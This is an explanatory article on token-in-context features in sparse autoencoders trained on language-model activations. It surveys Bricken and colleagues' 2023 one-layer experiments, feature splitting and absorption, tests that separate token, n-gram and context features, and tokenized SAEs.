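# Token-in-context features in sparse autoencoders

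## What a token-in-context feature is

A token-in-context feature is a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that responds mainly to one token, and only in one kind of text. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts. The standard example of a token-in-context feature responds to the word "the" in mathematical writing. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic unexpectedly found many such features in a single-layer language model. "The" has the same grammatical function in a mathematics textbook as anywhere else, so one might expect a model to represent the word and the subject separately. Researchers still disagree about whether the model itself represents the word and the subject together or the autoencoder combines them.

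### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text. Every later component adds its output to this vector.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two main kinds of component. Attention moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works within a single position. It takes many weighted sums of the stream, adds a bias to each, and passes the results through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The results are the activations of the MLP's neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large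 Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one position's stream, and an MLP then combines them into a feature for the bridge. At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Single neurons are poor units for explaining a network because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Anthropic's model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Any further features must overlap with others, so measuring one feature picks up some interference from those it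 overlaps with. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

### The autoencoder and the 2023 experiment

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to undo superposition in a small language model with one attention block, one MLP block of 512 ReLU neurons, and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection that leans heavily toward scientific writing.

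Write $x$ for the 512 neuron activations at one token. The autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$ and takes a weighted sum for each feature, with that feature's own weights (a row of $W_e$) and its own bias (an entry of $b_e$). The ReLU leaves each feature either at zero or active to some positive degree. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds $x$ by adding up the features' directions. These are the columns of $W_d$, each of length one, and each counts in proportion to its feature's activation. Training minimizes

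$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 .$$

The squared error term rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, so training favors reconstructions of $x$ that use few active features. Much of the suspicion about token-in-context features starts from this penalty, since a single feature for "the" in mathematics can take the place of two active features, one for "the" and one for mathematics.

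The loss has no term for the model's predictions, so the autoencoder is not trained to fit a feature's effect on the next token. That effect is therefore independent evidence about the feature.

Bricken and colleagues collected training data by running the model over 40 million passages and sampling 250 tokens from each. They used about 8 billion of the resulting activation vectors. Runs A/0 to A/5 share one penalty coefficient and differ in dictionary size, the number of features. A/0 has 512, the same as the number of neurons, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384, and A/5 has 131,072. A label such as A/0/341 means feature 341 of run 0 on transformer A. Transformer B differs only in its random seed. When A/1's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79 percent of the MLP's improvement in prediction, and with A/5's it kept 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues consider such percentages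 overestimates, because a model with its MLP switched off may be an especially bad baseline.

### Three kinds of feature

A *single-token feature* fires on one token regardless of context. Bricken and colleagues found many of these in small dictionaries. One kind fires on " P" (with a leading space), the token that starts a word such as "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits it in two.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, turned the idea into a test and applied it to 3.9 million features from six models. They list the 20 tokens that activate a feature most. The feature passes if the second-highest activation is at least 30 percent below the highest, one word and its variants fill at least 60 percent of the list, and that word is complete. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, 91 percent of the features that pass are in the first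 layer, where activations still closely reflect the identity of the current token. The test covers only a feature's strongest activations, so it does not check whether the feature also fires on the same word in other kinds of text. A feature for "the" in physics could therefore pass without being a single-token feature in the strict sense.

A *context feature* fires on most tokens of one kind of text. The feature A/0/45 seems to fire on every token of base64, an encoding that represents binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

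A *token-in-context feature* fires mainly on one token and only in one kind of text. For example, A/0/20 fires on "<" in HTML, and A/0/341 fires mainly, but not exclusively, on "the" in mathematics.

### "The" in mathematical text

A/0/341 comes from the smallest dictionary and fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. To find its effect on the next token, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its direction by the MLP's output weights, by a linear approximation of the normalization step before the output, and by the unembedding matrix. This gives the feature's logit weights, which measure how much it raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. The feature most strongly raises the scores of generic mathematical nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem", and it also raises the score of the adjective "latter".

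The feature also fires on "special" and "this". Like "the", these words come before the rest of a noun phrase ("special case", "this theorem"), so the feature's logit weights, which boost mathematical nouns, help the prediction there too. A more accurate description of A/0/341 is that it predicts a noun phrase in mathematical text, for which "the" is the strongest cue. If it simply meant "the" in mathematics, its activations on "special" and "this" would be mistakes.

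Bricken and colleagues hold that every feature in a one-layer model both detects something in the text so far and acts on the next token. A base64 feature, for example, fires on base64 and makes more base64 likely. Describing features as actions is unusually well justified in their model because only normalization and the unembedding follow its single MLP, so a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear. In a deeper model, an early feature acts largely through later layers, and its logit weights can miss much of its effect.

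Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. The usual way to check is to intervene on the feature. Bricken and colleagues subtracted features from the activations and recorded which predictions got worse, and they held features at a high value while the model generated text. But their detailed case studies are of context features (Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew). They base their claims about A/0/341 on its activations and logit weights.

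In run A/4, on a model with 512 neurons, over a hundred features respond primarily to "the" in different contexts. (Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as "hundreds", without specifying a run.) Periods and other common words, such as "a" and "of", also have their own sets of features. Many of these arise by feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. The same dictionaries also contain apparent trigram features, such as one that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". These depend on particular neighboring tokens rather than on the kind of text.

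*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), from a separate group a few weeks earlier, describes something similar. One feature fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other features fire on apostrophes in different settings, one in "I'll" and "they'll", the other in "don't" and "won't". The context here is only the adjacent letters, so these features are closer to n-gram features than A/0/341 is.

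### How a network can compute the pair

A single ReLU neuron can detect when two conditions hold together. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of −1.5. One input is 1 when the current token is "the", the other is 1 when the text is mathematical, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron is then active only when "the" appears in mathematical text.

| Current token | Text | Sum of inputs | After the bias | Output |
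|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | mathematics | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "the" | other | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| other | mathematics | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| other | other | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the response to the pair would be the sum of the responses to each input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) uses the same construction with a bias of −1, which gives an output of exactly 1 when both inputs are present. A bias of −1.5 gives a weaker output, but a lone input must then exceed 1.5, rather than 1, to activate the neuron.

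A layer of 512 neurons would soon run out if each pair needed its own. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network can manage with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided that few inputs are active at a time. In their construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both "the" and mathematics recovers that pair. Inputs outside the pair can also make these neurons fire, but those inputs differ from neuron to neuron, so averaging reduces the false alarms. The proof covers on-off inputs and very large numbers of features, and it shows that such packing is possible, but not that Anthropic's model does it. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights allows the same readout, so being able to read a pair off a layer is weak evidence that training put it there.

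Of the two inputs, the token is the easy one, since its embedding is already in the stream at its own position. The context has to come from attention. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. An attention head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and adds up what those positions supply. In six of the first-layer heads, the weights spread over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens are there. The normalizing sum, which makes the weights add to one, then stays fairly stable from text to text, and Gibson could replace it with values taken from a single calibration text. What is left is plain addition:

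$$\text{context input to neuron } j \;\approx\; \sum_i \mathrm{pos}_i \cdot \mathrm{contribution}(j, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\mathrm{pos}_i$ is the weight that position gets regardless of content. Each token of the surrounding text nudges the neuron up or down by an amount that one can compute from the model's weights.

Gibson fixed the current token as " the" and picked out the neurons that these sums affect most, setting the cutoff low enough to include at least 100. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "centre", "London" and "NHS" push its activation up, "color", "center", "Texas" and "baseball" push it down, and the result depends on the balance over a long window. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing and code. Across 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution.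 It did worse on unusual prose. For a neuron that responds to religious text, it was consistently too low on the Bible, where words like "the" and "of" occur at an abnormal rate.

This is the context half of the conjunction, measured at the token where a "the" feature would need it. It does not establish the whole conjunction, because Gibson did not set out to show that the neurons stay at zero on other tokens. Neuron 704 may well respond to British spelling in general. The analysis also covers only the first layer and relies on GPT-2 adding a position vector to each embedding. It is much harder to apply to models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares.

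Newer evidence about the joining step comes from research on a related problem, how a model assembles a word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that attention writes a small signal specific to the word's first token, and the MLP combines it with the local embedding into a representation of the whole word. Zeroing that MLP's output lowered the paper's score for a well-formed word from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest effect of any MLP layer. The signal here comes from one neighboring token rather than a long passage, but attention still supplies the context and the MLP still combines it with the current token. Bricken and colleagues had guessed at these roles in 2023. They noted that a single attention head can relate only a few items at a time, while an MLP is well placed to compute conjunctions of many tokens, and they offered this as a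 reason why context and token-in-context features are so common in the MLP.

But an SAE's encoder is also a layer of ReLU units with biases, so it can do the arithmetic in the table just as an MLP can. A pair in the dictionary may therefore come from the model or from the autoencoder.

### Neurons for "die"

Individual neurons had shown the same pattern before Anthropic turned to autoencoders. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP with SoLU, which multiplies each value by its softmax share of the layer: $\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Because this shrinks a feature spread over many neurons but preserves one on a single neuron, training favors aligning features with neurons.

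In the early layers of their larger models, Elhage and colleagues found three neurons for the word "die". One fires on it in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none fires on the English word. Other neurons fire on "<" in Python, in chat logs, or in XML and HTML. Many early neurons fit the pattern "token X in language Y", so they suggested treating these neurons as a family indexed by X and Y, and Bricken and colleagues later suggested the same for SAE features. On that view, the hundred-odd "the" features are one row in a table of tokens and contexts, and an analyst might describe the table instead of every cell.

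The "die" neurons did not come from an autoencoder, so they support the view that models can represent a token and its context as a pair. They are weaker evidence that models do this for "the". German "die" is an article and English "die" is usually a verb, so a model that did not distinguish them would predict badly. "The" means the same in physics as in mathematics, and only the likely continuation differs. The neuron findings were also exploratory, and Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging a neuron by the passages that activate it most.

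They also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes had several narrower counterparts in a larger one. For example, the small model had one neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context, while the larger model had separate neurons for particular tokens in German, such as "die".

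## How larger dictionaries split token and context features

SAE features become more specialized when the dictionary grows and the model stays fixed, just as neurons became more specialized as the model grew. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that it often turns the single-token and context features of a small dictionary into token-in-context features in a larger one.

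Each dictionary comes from its own training run, so features don't literally divide as dictionaries get larger. Researchers can only compare finished dictionaries and look for features in one that correspond to features in another. What counts as a split therefore depends on how they match features.

### "The" in mathematics, from 512 to 16,384 features

The smallest dictionary, A/0, has three features for tokens in technical writing. To trace how such features divide in the larger A/1 and A/2, Bricken and colleagues compared when the features fire. Let $g_t$ and $h_t$ be the activations of two features at token $t$. Their cosine similarity over a set of tokens $T$ is

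$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} g_t h_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} g_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} h_t^2}} .$$

Bricken and colleagues linked two features if their masked cosine similarity exceeded about 0.4. To get this value, they computed the cosine similarity once over the tokens where the first feature fires and once over the tokens where the second fires, then kept the larger result.

Masking stops a narrow feature from losing its link to a broad one just because the narrow one fires less often. Suppose a broad feature fires on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one fires on 100 of those, both always with strength 1. Their similarity is only 0.32 over all the tokens, but it is 1 over the 100 tokens where the narrow feature fires. Bricken and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing how varied splitting is, so the number of links means little by itself.

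The narrower features favor different next words:

| Feature | Dictionary size | Kind of text | Nouns it favors after "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | 512 | mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | 16,384 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | 16,384 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | 16,384 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

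The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which comes before a slightly different set of noun phrases.

The logit weights are good evidence that these divisions among uses of "the" are not arbitrary, because the autoencoder's training does not use the model's predictions. But the weights do not show whether the model represents each pairing of token and context as a unit, because a direction made by adding a general "the" component to a field-theory component would also raise the logit of "Lagrangian".

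Features from one dictionary can both split and merge to form the features of the next, so the graph is not a tree, in which every narrow feature would descend from a single broader one. This is unsurprising for token-in-context features, which have two natural parents, the token and the context.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found similar merging in GPT-2 Small. They compared feature directions across SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. Some features in a larger SAE closely matched several in a smaller one. Others matched none, so a narrow feature in a large dictionary is not always the product of a split. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fires on "make sure" and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest neighbor in the smaller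 SAE. Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information that it had missed.

### Two puzzles that splitting explains

Some features in the small dictionaries looked like errors at first, such as the single-token feature for " P". A model can learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without using its MLP, so there was no obvious reason for it to use MLP capacity on the token. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many " P" features, each for a different context and with different effects on the next token. They concluded that the model never had a single general " P" feature and that the small dictionary had merged many specific ones. They found the narrower " P" features by hand rather than through masked cosine similarity, so this example is less systematic than the mathematics one.

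A/1 has three features for base64, where A/0 has only A/0/45. Together the three seem to cover the same tokens as A/0/45. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters in base64 and A/1/2364 mostly on digits. Both raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature raises the probability of further digits much less.

The tokenizer explains this difference. It merges neighboring digits, so it splits the string "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", never "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". If the current token is a single digit, the next one cannot be a digit. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the model predict the next token even in a random string.

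The third feature, A/1/1544, seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded the passages that most activated each of the three features, only those for A/1/1544 contained readable ASCII text. They had not been looking for a distinction between kinds of base64. A/2 has many more base64 features.

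### Is there a final set of features?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealized set of "true features". On this view, the true features come in clusters that point in similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, features for periods in different contexts would all make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next. A small dictionary would cover each cluster with one less specific feature and still be a fair summary of the model, so choosing exactly the right dictionary size would matter less.

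Bricken and colleagues also saw how the conjecture could fail. A model might represent something as a continuous surface of directions, a "feature manifold", which no finite list of features describes uniquely. If subject matter changes gradually from mathematics to physics, for instance, the number of features used to cover that range is arbitrary. They suggested that manifolds might be why splitting continued, and that the question of the correct number of features may not be well-posed.

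Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reached a less hopeful conclusion by analyzing the training objective. If a data point activates two features that point in different directions, a single feature pointing at it could reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With enough features available, an optimal dictionary can therefore have one for every data point, or one for each group of points that lie in the same direction from the offset. An unlimited dictionary thus has an end state, but it is closer to a catalog of the training data than to a list of the model's parts. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Even A/5, the largest in its series, had only about one feature for every 60,000 activation vectors.

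Splitting can stop much sooner if the penalty is strong enough. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons and a task simple enough to limit how many meaningful features there could be. Dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. As the dictionary grew, the feature count kept rising with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 but leveled off with coefficients of 0.1 or more, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. In Dorrell's analysis, too, adding a feature no longer helps once every data point's reconstruction error is below a limit set by the penalty. A count such as "over a hundred features for 'the'" therefore depends partly on the dictionary size and penalty the researcher chose.

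### Training on the model's output

Splitting also depends on what the autoencoder has to reproduce. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) compares three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small, all with an L1 penalty. The standard kind reconstructs the activations at its own layer. An end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the model, and training minimizes the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. Such an SAE might produce the right output through computations the model does not normally use, so Braun and colleagues also trained a version that must also match the original activations at later layers.

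One study compared three SAEs from the middle of a model, all of which damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts. The standard SAE used about 26,000 features, and the end-to-end SAE with later-layer matching used about 15,000. The standard SAE's features were also closer to their nearest neighbors, with an average cosine similarity 0.04 higher than in the version with later-layer matching and 0.166 higher than in the plain end-to-end version. Split features tend to point in similar directions, so this suggests more splitting in the standard SAE.

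Braun and colleagues then drew a two-dimensional map of the features from the standard SAE and the end-to-end SAE with later-layer matching, and inspected some of the clusters.

| Cluster | Standard SAE | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|
| "by" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "at" | 19 | 11 |
| Features that favor openings such as "Moreover" | 67 | 3 |

They wrote cautiously that the first cluster "potentially suggests" more splitting in the standard SAE, and that the end-to-end features in the second "appear less fine-grained". The feature counts in these two clusters are weak evidence, because the end-to-end SAE has only 58 percent as many features overall and the clusters shrink by about the same proportion. The contexts are stronger evidence, because the end-to-end features respond to "by" or "from" in a broad range of text, while the standard SAE has separate features for "led by", "stop by"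 and "Posted by". Most of these separate features depend on a neighboring word, but one "at" feature fires in technical writing.

The third cluster has the clearest token-in-context features. One fires on full stops and line breaks in technical text and promotes "Additionally". Another fires on full stops in baking recipes and promotes "Afterwards". The cluster has 67 features from the standard SAE and 3 from the end-to-end SAE, but this probably overstates the gap, because another cluster of apparently similar features has 8 from the standard SAE and 19 from the end-to-end SAE. Combined, the two clusters have 75 features from the standard SAE and 22 from the end-to-end SAE, which is still a wider gap than the SAEs' overall sizes would produce.

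Some of the standard SAE's fine distinctions therefore seem to matter more for reconstructing activations than for reproducing the model's output. The comparison cannot show that this is true of all of them, because the end-to-end SAE still has several features for the same common words and is also trained with a sparsity penalty.

### Feature absorption

A general feature may also survive in a large dictionary but stop firing in some of the cases it seems to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They studied it with a spelling task because a word's first letter is easy to check.

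Researchers gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a few examples of words with their first letters, and then a new word to complete in the same way. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the residual stream at the new word whether the word started with that letter. They then looked for the SAE feature closest to each probe, using Google DeepMind's public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. None of these SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes.

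In one SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it did not fire on " short", which the "starts with S" probe classified correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

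Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used this component. Switching off feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the probe's direction from it, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the information that "short" starts with S was still in the model, but the dictionary had moved it into the feature for the word.

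To measure how common this is, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the main features for that letter fired. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed. It rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including those for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or the general feature fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another position.

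Some splits leave no such holes. One SAE had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues considered this harmless because the two features are easy to identify and together cover words starting with either form of the letter.

The proposed cause is a hierarchy combined with the sparsity penalty. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. Whenever $s$ is present, so is $g$. Chanin and colleagues considered a pair of SAE features with a degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

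| SAE feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| general | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ | $1$ |

For "short", the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The total activation is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption, when the general feature does not fire. If decoder directions must have length one, as in Bricken and colleagues' SAE, the specific feature would have to fire more strongly to compensate. Full absorption would then reduce the total from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, which would still lower the penalty.

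This proof covers only one family of weights. Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no feature fires only when another one is also active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. Absorption satisfies this rule because the general feature fires only on cases that the specific features leave out, so absorption is a form of splitting. Dorrell tested the rule on about 3,700 features of a GPT-2 Small SAE and found no violations among 14 million pairs. This fits the theory but does not prove that the SAE is optimal, since a dictionary can satisfy the rule without being optimal.

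Researchers are still looking for a remedy for absorption. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) added a training condition that ties general and specific features together, and their SAEs learned such pairs significantly better than existing ones. On image data, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that absorption still systematically damaged the hierarchies in current SAEs, both when general features failed to activate and when they only activated more weakly.

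### Gaps in a general "the" feature

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, so applying their findings to "the" is an inference. "The" in mathematics is a special case of "the", much as "short" is a special case of words that start with S. If a dictionary has features for both, the general one may not activate where the mathematical one does. Absorption would produce this gap even if the model represented "the" identically in every text, so the gap does not show that the model represents "the" differently in mathematics. The same ambiguity arises when a mathematics feature does not activate on "the".

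The gap may also be partial, with the general feature firing more weakly instead of not firing at all. A/0/341 fires on "special" and "this" as well as "the", so its hierarchy with a general "the" feature is imperfect. Chanin and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the specific feature appeared with the general one 95 percent of the time and alone otherwise. The SAE's general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the general one appeared alone. The general feature was equally strong in the simulated data in both cases, so the autoencoder caused the drop.

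## How they differ from single-token and n-gram features

A feature that fires on only some occurrences of "the" may be a single-token feature that misses some cases, an n-gram feature, or a token-in-context feature. Besides the token itself, an n-gram feature requires a fixed sequence of neighbors, while a token-in-context feature requires some sign of the right kind of text, which many different words can supply. The passages that activate the feature most can look much the same in all three cases, so a researcher has to change the text to find out what makes it fire.

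In ideal cases, these changes would have the following effects:

| Change to the text | Single-token feature | N-gram feature | Token-in-context feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in the token alone | fires | silent | silent or weak |
| Keep only the last two or three tokens | fires | fires | silent, unless they reveal the kind of text |
| Replace the neighbors with other words from the same kind of text | fires | silent | fires |
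| Move only the token to another kind of text | fires | silent | silent |

These tests can't distinguish a single-token feature from a token-in-context feature when the token occurs in only one kind of text. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, A/1/3949 fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the period that follows. If "pone" rarely appears outside citations, the feature is both a single-token feature and a token-in-context feature. The Arabic prefix for "the" raises the same problem, since its script already identifies the kind of text.

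### Three hard cases

A/2/12310 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Bricken and colleagues call it a "trigram" feature, but the third token is the one it predicts. If the tokenizer splits the term into "COVID", "-" and "19", the feature has to fire on the hyphen, and it detects a two-token sequence. A feature for hyphens in medical writing would also fire in "beta-blocker" and would not be expected to favor "19". Attention alone could make this prediction by moving information from "COVID" to the hyphen, but the model also uses its MLP.

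The second case is a chain of features in the large dictionary A/4 that complete the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", standard wording in the licenses at the top of open-source files. Each feature raises the score of the next word, and that word activates the next feature. Bricken and colleagues compare such chains to finite state automata, machines that step through a fixed set of states. The features are connected only through the text, and the model did not learn them as a unit.

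The features in this chain are almost on-off and respond to a very specific situation, so Bricken and colleagues think the model has probably memorized the phrase. That would make them n-gram features, although any one of them could pass for a token-in-context feature, such as "A" in legal text in capitals. Running the model on a different disclaimer in capitals would be a good way to test this. Being part of a chain does not by itself make a feature an n-gram feature. Another chain produces variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with one feature for the words in capitals and another for the underscores. Any words can fill such a name, so the underscore feature is closer to a token-in-context feature.

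The third case comes from a larger model. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fed Gemma-2-2B almost every token in its vocabulary, each preceded only by the marker that starts a text. None of the 255,994 tokens activated feature 3450 at layer 18. When they put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature. "Soundness" activated it most strongly, followed by "flawless", and the 39 also included "manageable" and "reassurance".

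This feature does not activate on lone tokens, so it is not a single-token feature, but that result does not show what else it needs. Like an n-gram feature, it depends on an adjacent token, but many different second words can activate it. The second words in the reported examples are all favorable, so the feature may respond to a good quality mentioned before a contrasting point. It is a family of bigrams (two-token sequences) if it activates only after "Despite", but it depends on a kind of sentence if openings such as "For all its" also activate it.

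Liu and colleagues also found a feature, number 1830 at the same layer, that probably responds to "in the" in several languages. It looked like a "the" feature because "the" dominated its 45 activating passages on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, but "the" alone did not activate it. The 22 tokens that did activate it on their own included "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "Nel" and "Nella", which mean "in the". English usually needs two tokens for this phrase and Italian can use one, so the same feature would be an n-gram feature in English and a single-token feature in Italian.

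### The control with shuffled weights

An SAE may find a pattern because the model learned it or because the text contains it. To separate these possibilities, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained transformer and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Shuffling keeps the same weight values but destroys what the model learned.

The SAE still found many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file", "nature" and the period. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

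Single-token features probably still appear in a shuffled model because each token keeps its own vector, and random weights carry some of that difference into the MLP. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything. Interpretable token-in-context features did not appear in the shuffled model, so they seem to depend on training. But the control does not show that the trained model combines the token and the context. An SAE could also learn a feature for "the" in physics text from a model that had learned to represent "the" and physics separately, but not from a shuffled model.

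### A lookup table for tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied why so many features in SAEs for trained models respond to short sequences. Their main example was a widely used public SAE for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the features in such SAEs reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 percent reconstruct common bigrams, with some features in both groups.

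*Tokenized SAEs* proposes two causes. The first is that an activation closely resembles the one that its last few tokens would produce alone. A longer post of the same name compares the activations at the end of about 38,000 prompts with those of every token in the vocabulary on its own. The closest match was the prompt's last token more than 20 percent of the time, at every layer and in every model tested. For GPT-2, chance would give about one match in 50,000.

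The second cause is frequency. Some short sequences are over a million times as common as others in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A feature that reconstructs a common sequence therefore lowers the training loss more than one that reconstructs a rare sequence equally well. In line with this, the SAE reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that replacing a full activation with the one from a short sequence damages the model's predictions. Even when the two activations are close in squared error, the wider context can matter a great deal for predicting the next word.

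Their solution gives each token its own vector in the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d + W_{lookup}(t).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the residual stream at token $t$, and $W_{lookup}(t)$ is that token's vector in a lookup table. The other terms and the encoder are the same as in an ordinary SAE. Each vector starts as a scaled copy of the activation that the token produces alone, and training then adjusts it. The table can supply what all occurrences of "the" have in common, which leaves the features to supply the rest.

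Adding the table removes the sparsity incentive for token-in-context features. The table supplies "the" without counting toward the sparsity limit, so representing "the" in physics text with a general physics feature is just as sparse as using a dedicated feature for "the" in physics. Dooms and Wilhelm expect features such as "the" in mathematics to become less likely, but they had not tested this. Their SAE still has a feature for commas inside parentheses, so the table does not eliminate all features that combine a token with its surroundings.

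At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active features. Across several layers, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the method on the larger Pythia-1.4B and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when a reconstruction replaced the real activations:

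| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

They trained these SAEs only briefly. The comparison also favors the tokenized SAE, because its table adds tens of thousands of vectors. In reply to a reader who raised this for GPT-2, they reported that a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 features plus its table beat an ordinary one with about 49,000 features. Those two SAEs have roughly the same total number of vectors, but the ordinary one was still improving slightly faster when training stopped. Tokenized SAEs also tended to have more dead features, which never fire. These made up 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 Small.

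Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each SAE by hand, without knowing which SAE they came from, to find out whether the features themselves had changed. They rated complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions). A top-k SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token.

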